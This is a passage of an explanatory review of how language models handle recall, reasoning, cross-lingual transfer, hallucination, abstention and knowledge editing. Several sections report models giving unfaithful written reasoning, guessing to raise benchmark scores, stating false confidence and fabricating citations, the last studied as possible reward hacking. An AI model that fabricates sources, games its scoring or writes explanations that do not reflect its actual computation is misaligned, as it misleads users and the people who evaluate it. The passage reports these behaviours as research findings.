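Like *FAC2E*, these methods grade only what a model writes, which may not match its computation. A model could recall an answer immediately and then write a plausible derivation, which a grader would count as reasoning. Wang and colleagues' comparison of recall and reasoning cites work by Turpin, Lanham, Chen and others showing that models' explanations can be unfaithful in this way. Written steps can also be incomplete. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025), even when Llama 3 8B answered correctly, its text contained only 87% of the expected facts. The model may have used the missing facts without writing them, or reached the answer another way.

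### Signals inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of recall and reasoning in the hidden states of unmodified models. The study covers 16 models and 24 benchmarks, but most of the internal measurements come from Qwen2.5-7B, with some also from two other models.

Wang and colleagues first measured how many numbers in the hidden state were close to zero at the end of each question. The benchmarks differed in the lower layers, and adjusting for question length barely changed their order. But when the same ending, "Answer:", was added to every question, the differences shrank and the order changed considerably, so the count seems to depend largely on how a question ends. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks showed no statistically significant difference with or without the new ending.

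A second test, using two knowledge benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks, gave a clearer contrast. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe to identify the correct option from the hidden state before the model had written anything. The table shows how much more accurate Qwen's best probe was than always choosing the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Main demand | Probe's advantage, percentage points |
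| --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

In Llama and OLMo, the probes barely beat the baseline on the two reasoning benchmarks, as one would expect if models recall facts before they start writing but work out other answers as they go. The contrast remained when Wang and colleagues swapped the prompt formats used for the two kinds of benchmark.

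Question difficulty could explain much of it, though. Without an instruction to reason, Qwen answered 94.7% of SciQ questions correctly, but only 39.9% of BioMixQA and 38.6% of MathQA. A probe can hardly find the right answer in the hidden state if the model hasn't found it. The probe scored only four points higher on BioMixQA, the harder knowledge benchmark, than on LogiQA. A better comparison would match the questions by how often the model answers them correctly.

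Wang and colleagues also tracked how widely the model spread its attention over the text as it wrote. The spread fluctuated more during wrong answers than during right ones on all three benchmarks. This may help detect mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish recall from reasoning, since the pattern appeared on both recall and reasoning benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues stress that all these signals are correlational, because they did not remove components or patch hidden states. The wording of the options, the prompt format and the choice of benchmarks could all contribute to the patterns.

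One test removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and made "none of the above" the right answer. Accuracy fell by a median of 34.6 percentage points across six models, two benchmarks and prompts with and without an instruction to reason. Adding "none of the above" as a wrong option, while keeping the correct one, lowered accuracy by a median of only 1.2 points. A model that had worked out the answer should notice that it was missing, so the large drop suggests that models often rely on recognising the right option. Some may also just be reluctant to choose "none of the above". On MathQA, an instruction to reason step by step reduced the drop for Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3, but Llama 3.1 still lost much of its accuracy.

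## How do facts and reasoning carry over from one language to another?

A model that learned Nairobi's latitude from an English page may still use it to answer a question in Spanish. If a model stored a separate copy of every fact and procedure for each language, it could answer that question only if it had also read the latitude in Spanish. Alternatively, a model could convert every question into a common form, solve it there and convert the answer back into the original language.

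Most of the evidence suggests that large language models convert different languages into something close to a common form. The first layers handle the words of a particular language, the middle layers work largely with features that several languages share, and the last layers produce words in the language of the answer. If this account is right, translation inside the model should be fairly easy to separate from the work of the middle layers. The account fits reasoning better than it fits facts.

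### One circuit for "small" in three languages

The researchers who traced the Dallas question also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. They activated a feature for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the language of the question.

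The researchers tested this by changing one part at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese too. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. But the synonym swap only worked with the synonym features at six times their natural strength, so those features were probably only part of the mechanism.

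The team measured how common such sharing is by comparing the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that English and French versions of a paragraph shared more features in their last sentence than in their first, while unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. This suggests that some of the shared features represent meaning that builds up over the paragraph, rather than something incidental such as position in the text.

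None of this says how the shared middle depends on the languages in the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models themselves so that they could vary the mixture. They used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then trained a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers like the one in the Dallas experiment, and scored each of its features by how evenly it was active across languages:

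score = −Σ p log p / log 5

Here p is the share of the feature's active passages that are in a given language. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one active only in Arabic scores 0, and one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, higher in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same curve. Models with only four layers did not, so the three stages seem to need some depth. The 12-layer models are small, with 177 million weights, but Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with a billion weights, showed the same pattern.

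Harrasse and colleagues found a few language-specific features in the last layers that were active on at least half of all tokens in their language. When they switched off one language's features and added another's, the second language's word moved well up the ranking, though getting it to the top usually took further changes.

### Is the middle English?

Researchers disagree about what the middle layers contain. Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues, both cited in the transcoder study, found that middle layers favour English words before the word in the target language appears. The model may be translating the question into English, solving it and translating the answer back, or its middle layers may use representations that aren't specific to any language.

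The model trained without English shows that a shared middle doesn't require English. But English did have some influence when it dominated the training text, as it does for many models. As its share of the text grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%.

The Claude experiments suggest a way to reconcile the two readings. Claude's shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages. Those other words relied more on extra features for expressing a particular idea in a particular language. If the feature for largeness connects most strongly to "large", the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, will show an English word even though the feature is just as active in French. English would then be the default output of shared middle layers, and an English word in the lens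 would be weak evidence that the model had translated anything.

A model that strictly passed everything through English would tend to lose distinctions that English doesn't make, such as the one between French "tu" and "vous", unless it carried them by another route.

### Right in English, wrong in Japanese

Whatever the middle stage is, a fact can be lost on the way into it or on the way out. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often each happens in Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion weights. They collected 477 facts of ten kinds, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument, and wrote each as an unfinished sentence in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, which made 2,862 prompts. The model had to give the answer as its next token, and it did so for only 21.3% of the 2,385 non-English prompts.

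The researchers applied the logit lens at the end of each prompt. For Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise in the ranking at about layer 10 and reached first place, on average, at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. Across all five languages, the prompts divide as follows.

| English answer at layer 21 | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
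| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked first | 385 | 407 |
| Not ranked first | 123 | 1,470 |

In 407 of the 1,877 errors, or 21.7%, the model had the right English answer but failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer was not ranked first at layer 21, which Lu and colleagues treat as a failure of recall. The table also gives some evidence against a strict English route, because the right English word was not ranked first for 123 of the 508 correct answers. Those answers may have passed through English at a different layer or not at all. The count of English answers is also slightly lenient, because it includes tokens that formed only part of the right answer.

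To test whether the model converted badly because it translates badly, the researchers gave it the English answers and asked for a translation, with prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish". It got 56.1% right. They compare this with the 21.3% for factual questions, but that overstates the gap, because only the translation prompt supplies the English answer. The fairer comparison is with the 792 prompts where the English answer already ranked first. The model converted 385 of those, or 48.6%.

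Still, requested translation and internal conversion are not quite the same process. Both depend mainly on the MLP layers from 22 to 27. But the cosine similarity between the neurons' activity in the two tasks averaged only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to push the model towards the pattern it uses when someone asks for a translation. They computed

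translation vector = average hidden state when translating − average hidden state when recalling

and added the result to the hidden state at the end of each factual prompt, at layer 21. A single vector served all the languages. The rate of successful conversion, averaged over the five languages, rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. For Chinese it rose from zero to 67%.

Their second repair dealt with how the model recalls facts. To complete "The official religion in Thailand is", the model first brings the word "religion" to the end of the prompt and then replaces it with "Buddhism". At layer 16, the English word for the relation ranked first in 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Removing the five attention heads that mattered most for each kind of fact in English sharply reduced accuracy on the prompts in other languages that the model had been getting right, so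 it was using the English heads for those prompts. Removing them made almost no difference on the prompts it had been getting wrong, which suggests that it wasn't using them there.

The model used the heads again when it was given five solved examples before the question. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from such prompts at layer 3, doubled the average and added it to prompts without examples. The table shows accuracy with this recall vector, with the translation vector and with both.

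| % correct | Unaltered | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 19.0 points from both vectors, with a gain of 37.6 points in the weakest language and almost none in French. The table gives slightly larger values for the first two figures, probably because the headline numbers average several ways of dividing the data.

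The vectors are a fairly weak repair. Just putting five examples in the prompt worked better, and so, overall, did fine-tuning. The recall vector also raised accuracy in English by 11 points, so part of its effect is unrelated to crossing between languages. It may just make the model more likely to give a short factual answer.

The experiment is much stronger evidence about where the facts are stored. The same two vectors were added to every question, so they can't have contained the currency of Brazil or the religion of Thailand. The answers must have come from the weights and been accessible from a Chinese prompt. Much of the knowledge that seemed to be missing in Chinese was in the model, which had failed to use it.

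Asking the model to explicitly translate each question into English, answer it and translate the answer back worked less well than using the vectors, and errors accumulated across the three steps. For example, a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* became an English question about the cathedral, and the model answered "Latin". All these results come from one small model and ten kinds of fact.

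### Reasoning travels better than facts

If recall is what fails between languages, questions that need no recall should carry over well. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, had already tested this on models that are now old, including Llama-2 and Mistral at seven billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on a task in English and tested it in nine other languages. To measure how much carried over, they took the questions a model answered correctly in English, found the share it also answered correctly in the other language, and corrected for guessing:

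transfer = (share also correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. If a model correctly answers in Polish 85% of the questions it got right in English, the transfer, corrected for guessing, is (0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 80%.

On one set of yes-or-no questions that required several facts, transfer was higher in every language when the prompt supplied those facts, and in Llama-2 it rose with the number supplied. To isolate reasoning, Hu and colleagues wrote problems that require no stored facts: sums, instructions for rearranging lists of words, and inferences about invented names. (If Alex is Aurora Vale, and everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, then Alex is Omicron Delta.) On these problems, transfer often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages.

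The main exceptions for Llama-2 were Arabic and Hebrew, in which it was weak. Versions of the models with extra training in Hebrew reached more than 95%. The original difficulty seems to have been interpreting the sentences rather than reasoning about them, since a model can't apply a rule to a sentence it can't interpret.

These problems were close to a best case for transfer. They followed fixed templates that the model had already been trained on in English, and numerals look much the same in most of the languages tested. The contrast with recall is convincing, but the 90% figure may not hold for reasoning in general.

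Hu and colleagues also found that the neurons active during recall overlapped less between languages than those active during reasoning. They suggest that models store knowledge separately for each language. The later work on Llama-3.2-3B suggests that, at least for common facts, the overlap may instead be lower because some prompts fail to trigger a shared recall mechanism, since a single vector enabled the model to recall so many of these facts. Neither experiment settles whether models separately store obscure facts that appeared in only one language in the training data, where separate storage is most plausible.

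A more recent study looks at harder reasoning, and finds larger differences between languages. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers wanted to know how much the models had worked out before writing it down. They gave them the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages (a test called MGSM), cut the written reasoning short at various points and demanded an answer. The score for hidden reasoning is an average over all the cuts:

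score = average of (share of problems solved) × (1 − share of those whose answer was already in the text)

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems when its reasoning is cut off halfway, and in a quarter of those the answer has already appeared in what it wrote. That cut contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

The largest of the three main models, with 32 billion weights, scored 0.53 in English and 0.51 in German but only 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. On competition mathematics its score fell to 0.06 in English and zero in Swahili, so hard problems seem to need the written steps in any language.

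The low scores in Swahili don't necessarily mean that reasoning itself transfers badly. The measure falls whenever the model fails to solve a problem, and it may fail because it has misread the Swahili. That would fit what happened with Llama-2 in Hebrew. Liu and colleagues also found that the right answer rose through the layers in much the same way in every language, which suggests a common procedure. This doesn't show whether that procedure is English, because every answer was a number that looked the same in all 11 languages. The hidden states provide better evidence. In widely used languages such as German, they stayed close to those for the English version of the problem even when the model got the answer wrong, while in Swahili they were further from English throughout.

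Some of the apparent reasoning was recall. The researchers took problems that a model could solve without writing any reasoning and changed one number in each. In about 30% of cases, at least one of ten attempts still gave the old answer. This figure somewhat overstates memorisation, because about a tenth of the changes didn't alter the correct answer.

### Taking the language out of the hidden state

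If the middle layers reason in a shared form, they should be able to do without information about which language they are handling. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed that information from ten open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion weights. At each layer they averaged the hidden states at the end of many questions, separately for each of 11 languages. They split these averages into a part that the languages share and a set of directions along which they differ. If the columns of a matrix M are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edit is

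new h = h − λ M Mᵀ h

where h is the hidden state and λ sets how much to remove. With a single language direction (0, 1) and a hidden state of (3, 4), setting λ to 1 gives (3, 0) and setting it to 0.5 gives (3, 2). In the main tests, the researchers removed the language directions in the middle layers and restored them higher up, so that the model could still answer in the language of the question.

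All ten models did slightly better on MGSM, with average gains of 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. QwQ-32B went from 83.3% to 84.6%, which is 36 more correct answers out of 2,750.

Accuracy rose as Zhao and colleagues removed more of the language directions and fell when they amplified them, steeply for QwQ. But as they removed more, the models increasingly switched to English, whatever language the question was in. Removing the directions from the upper layers disrupted the output language most, as the three-stage account predicts.

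Despite the drift, the models' improvement in the main tests probably did not come only from switching to reasoning in English, because the share of answers in the language of the question held steady or rose (from 56% to 60% for QwQ). But the three Qwen-3 models matched the language of the question only about 27% of the time before the edit, so the edit had little room to lower that share.

The gains warrant caution for other reasons too. The unedited Qwen-2.5 model with three billion weights scored 60.8% on the Russian problems in one comparison and 71.2% in another, a larger difference than nearly all the single-language improvements on this test. Some models also improved in English, one of them from 79.2% to 84.8%, which is hard to explain as overcoming the handicap of a weaker language. The main results compare edited models with unedited ones, not with models that had the same number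 of random directions removed.

The experiment supports only a limited kind of separability. A model can lose much of the information in its middle layers about the current language and be no worse at solving the problem. This result isn't specific to reasoning, because scores on a test of general knowledge also rose, in QwQ's case from 76.3% to 79.1%. It also doesn't separate reasoning from interpretation, because the edit focuses on the last token of the question and the model can still use the earlier words in their original form.

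Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for a representation that human languages share with code and mathematical notation. They expressed 18 concepts, such as a rule of logic or the overlap of two sets, in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. For each of five models with up to eight billion weights, they averaged each concept's hidden states over the six forms and kept the ten directions along which the concepts differed most. They then replaced a concept's values along those directions in one form with its values from another form, such as English. Between 90 and 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Swapping the values along the ten directions with the most overall variation preserved only 60 to 74%.

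This is weaker evidence for a common core than it sounds, because swapping ten random directions preserved about 99%. A swap scores higher the less it changes, so swapping directions that the model doesn't use scores highest. Removing the ten concept directions did change the output, so the models do use them, but removing five directions that track surface form changed it more in every model. Surface form also explained far more of the similarity between hidden states than the concept did.

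In one comparison, Yuan and Su replaced the whole hidden state and found that English was more interchangeable with mathematical notation (65 to 73% of top tokens preserved) than with Chinese (27 to 50%). This measure may be misleading, because a state taken from an English sentence will tend to produce English words next, which counts as a failure in a Chinese sentence even if the meaning has survived. A better test would insert a different concept and check whether the answer changed to match, as the Anthropic team did when it replaced "small" with "hot".

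## What happens when a model fills in what it was not told?

When Llama-3.2-3B failed to recall a fact from a Japanese prompt, it still produced a word, because some token always gets the highest score, even when the prompt and the weights don't determine the correct answer. The model may fill the gap with a word that any reader would have supplied, or with an invented date.

### Three kinds of gap

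Gaps differ in who could fill them:

- Omitted words. In "Ana ordered tea and Luis coffee", any reader supplies a second "ordered".
- Open details. "Who played Annie?", an example from Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Only the person asking knows which one they mean.
- Missing facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

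The training loss is computed the same way in all three cases, whether or not anyone could have known the next token. The context nearly settles what Luis did, so a trained model can put almost all its probability on one reading. For Annie, it will divide the probability among several actresses. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the best it can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365, for a loss of 5.9. Favouring "I don't know" would raise the loss, because a sentence that starts "Adam Kalai was born on" almost always continues with a date. The program then picks a token in every case, and the person reading the answer can't see how widely the model spread its probability.

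Developers can't simply train models to stop filling gaps, because a model that never filled gaps couldn't supply the omitted word "ordered" and so couldn't say what Luis drank. A proof checker does require people to write out every premise. But when a model fills in a birthday it doesn't know, it gives the wrong date about 364 times in 365.

Open details are the hardest of the three to handle because a sensible default is often what the person wanted. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which have one clear reading but lack information needed to solve the problem. For example, a question about the right dose of a drug might leave out the patient's weight. The wording doesn't show that anything is missing, and a model can assume a typical weight without saying so and answer confidently. *Learning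 to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, so they are unlikely to notice the gap.

### How often a base model must guess wrong

False statements that sound plausible are often called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, derived a minimum rate of hallucination for base models on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once matter because their share estimates how much remains unseen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For birthdays in a fixed format, the bound is

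error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its likelier outputs and their true share of the text. Training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the 20% falls only to about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, so the bound is uninformative.

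The result still allows for a finished product that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer from a database and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor model of text, with a large δ. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts their account with a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, a stricter standard than never stating a falsehood.

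### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, partly to make it decline to answer when it lacks a fact. Lindsey and colleagues traced how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same substitute features as in the Dallas experiment. Outside a conversation format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

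The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any conversation with an assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. The name "Michael Batkin" also activated features for unfamiliar names, which strengthened the "can't answer" group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

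The researchers tested this account by changing the features in the original model. When they activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was apparently not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most of the changes had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

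In this circuit, a familiar name can activate the known-answer features even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that other people wrote. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, the model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, and the known-answer features were inactive. When the researchers activated them, the model invented a paper.

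These results come from a few hand-picked prompts in one model from 2024. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding one circuit takes a person several hours. Some independent support comes from Ferrando and three co-authors (2024), who had already found directions in the hidden state that track whether a model recognises a person or a film. They could use these directions to make a model refuse questions about things it knew.

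If models rely on familiarity, invented names should be the easiest case for them, since nothing about such a name is familiar. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 made-up species of microbe, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown ones. The models declined in 66% of 11,399 replies and made something up in 33.6%. The range was very wide:

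| Model | Invented an answer, % of made-up species |
| --- | --- |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.5 |
| gpt-5 | about 2.5 |
| grok-4 | about 4 |
| llama-3.2-3b-instruct | 92 |

The models in this table date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. We also can't infer much from these rates about cases like Karpathy's, where the name is real.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle remove most guesses, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models works against it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p and the score for silence is zero. Any guess with some chance of success therefore beats silence. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score becomes

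p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

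Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions. The first declines to answer the other 300, while the second guesses and gets 30 of them right. Ordinary grading counts only correct answers, so the second model scores higher, 73% to 70%. If each wrong answer loses three points, the first model scores 700 and the second scores 730 − (270 × 3) = −80.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained falsehoods. They propose that the established benchmarks state a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points per error. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but the formula gives 3.) Adding search would not remove the incentive to guess under current scoring, because guessing still raises the expected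 score whenever the search fails.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't measure how much benchmark scoring contributes to guessing in real models. Benchmarks affect models through developers who want high scores. Post-training can also reward confident falsehoods directly if human raters like them, which *The System Hallucination Scale* lists as a separate explanation.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for evidence that training rewards fabricated citations, using 12 versions of open models from before and after post-training. The questions covered law, science and medicine, and some had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.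 A separate scoring model that saw only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may invent citations just because someone asked for them. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", because the study never changed the reward during training.

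### Stating the penalty is not enough

Models may guess because the scoring favours it, but telling them about a penalty for errors did little to make them more careful in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told ten models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points per error. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, even on a very hard exam where they were often wrong. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

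The researchers then asked each model for its confidence and counted its answer only if that figure passed the threshold, so the models no longer decided whether to answer. This raised every model's score on the hard exam. GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because they reported high confidence in too many wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points.

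GPT-5-nano was also the model that declined almost every question about invented microbes. The difference would make sense if its refusals depend on unfamiliar terms, since a hard exam question can be full of familiar ones. The microbe prompt also specified what to reply for an unknown species, and such wording can matter more than any penalty.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the effect of wording in 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion weights. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. If a benchmark reported only how often models abstain, readers could easily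 mistake this response to the wording for caution.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they didn't know their chances of being right. To rule this out, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it. At a probability of 70%, a model following the rule would answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon describes a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

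Training on the penalty has had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that put the target in the prompt and based the model's reward on it. The model's hallucination rate hardly changed from one target to another, which the earlier researchers blamed on sampling targets across the whole range. Moon trained one model on four thresholds, and it answered less as the threshold rose, but its decisions often didn't match the rule it was trained on. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes a more basic limit: a scoring rule rewards a model for using its chance of success but doesn't supply that chance.

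Wang and colleagues applied the threshold outside the model, which is a small case of separation because an engineer can then adjust caution without changing anything else. But this method needs accurate probabilities. Moon corrected a model's self-assessments using one set of trivia questions and applied the correction to another set. At a 75% threshold, this did worse than just adding the "I abstain" line.

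### Asking or assuming

When a user leaves out a detail, a model can ask about it, state an assumption and continue, or continue as if nothing were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three categories to classify how AI agents behave on long research tasks. Stating the assumption requires little effort from the user and lets them see the guess. Ordinary benchmarks give credit only for the expected answer, so they don't reward asking or hedging.

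Su and Cardie gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80% of the time. But when simply given the questions, the models usually answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less, although the passages could not show which version of *Annie* the user had in mind.

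Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence that they recognise it is weaker than the evidence that they don't show it, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled questions at random would still label half of the ambiguous ones correctly. The models rarely asked for clarification partly because the researchers told them to answer. All ten models are now old, and newer ones may ask more often.

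### Can internal signals reveal a guess?

A model's probabilities contain some information about whether it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did. Moon found a similar change in smaller models. The models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points after preference optimisation, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

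Confidence can also influence whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models the same 1,000 questions twice, the second time with an option to abstain. In Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention even after accounting for each question's difficulty and subject, and an intervention in one model showed that confidence was a cause. This is compatible with models ignoring a stated penalty for errors, because a model may abstain when its confidence is low but use much the same cut-off whatever the penalty.

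Hidden states might be a better guide to errors than stated confidence, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that they mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. The study compared correct answers with false ones that a model produces because the subject and the wrong answer are closely linked in its training. Corrupting the hidden states at each layer affected both kinds of answer in nearly the same way. Other researchers, including Orgad and colleagues, have reported that hidden states do carry information about errors. Both findings could be right if the errors those researchers studied were mostly guesses with no basis in stored knowledge.

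The false answer about Karpathy seems to come from association, since the model had learned that he worked on deep learning and that the paper was famous in that field. A detector of recall might therefore mistake that answer for a remembered fact, but flag a randomly chosen sport for Michael Batkin.

Even if a model reliably represents that a question has no answer, it could still answer anyway. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, found that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. Changing that tendency might therefore leave the model's knowledge intact.

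## Why does the mixture matter for correcting, deleting and checking?

People who run a language model sometimes need to correct an outdated fact, remove knowledge that could help someone do harm, or find out why the model gave a bad answer. Each job requires working on one ability without changing the others. Researchers have measured how entanglement interferes with correcting and deleting, but the claim that separation would make models easier to check is still based mostly on argument.

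### Rewriting one fact

Retraining a large model every time a fact changes would cost far too much. Dietterich (2024), in *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, counts this among the reasons to keep facts apart from language skill. Knowledge editing tries to change the fact inside the weights instead. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known early method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats part of an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. To make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

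1. Find the key. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the numbers that reach the layer's output matrix, W, at the last token of the name. This average is k*.
2. Find the value. Search for an output of W, called v*, that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
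3. Change W so that it turns k* into v* and disturbs its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k* · C⁻¹k*)

Here C records which inputs tend to be large together, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The addition is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. For any other key k, it changes the output by

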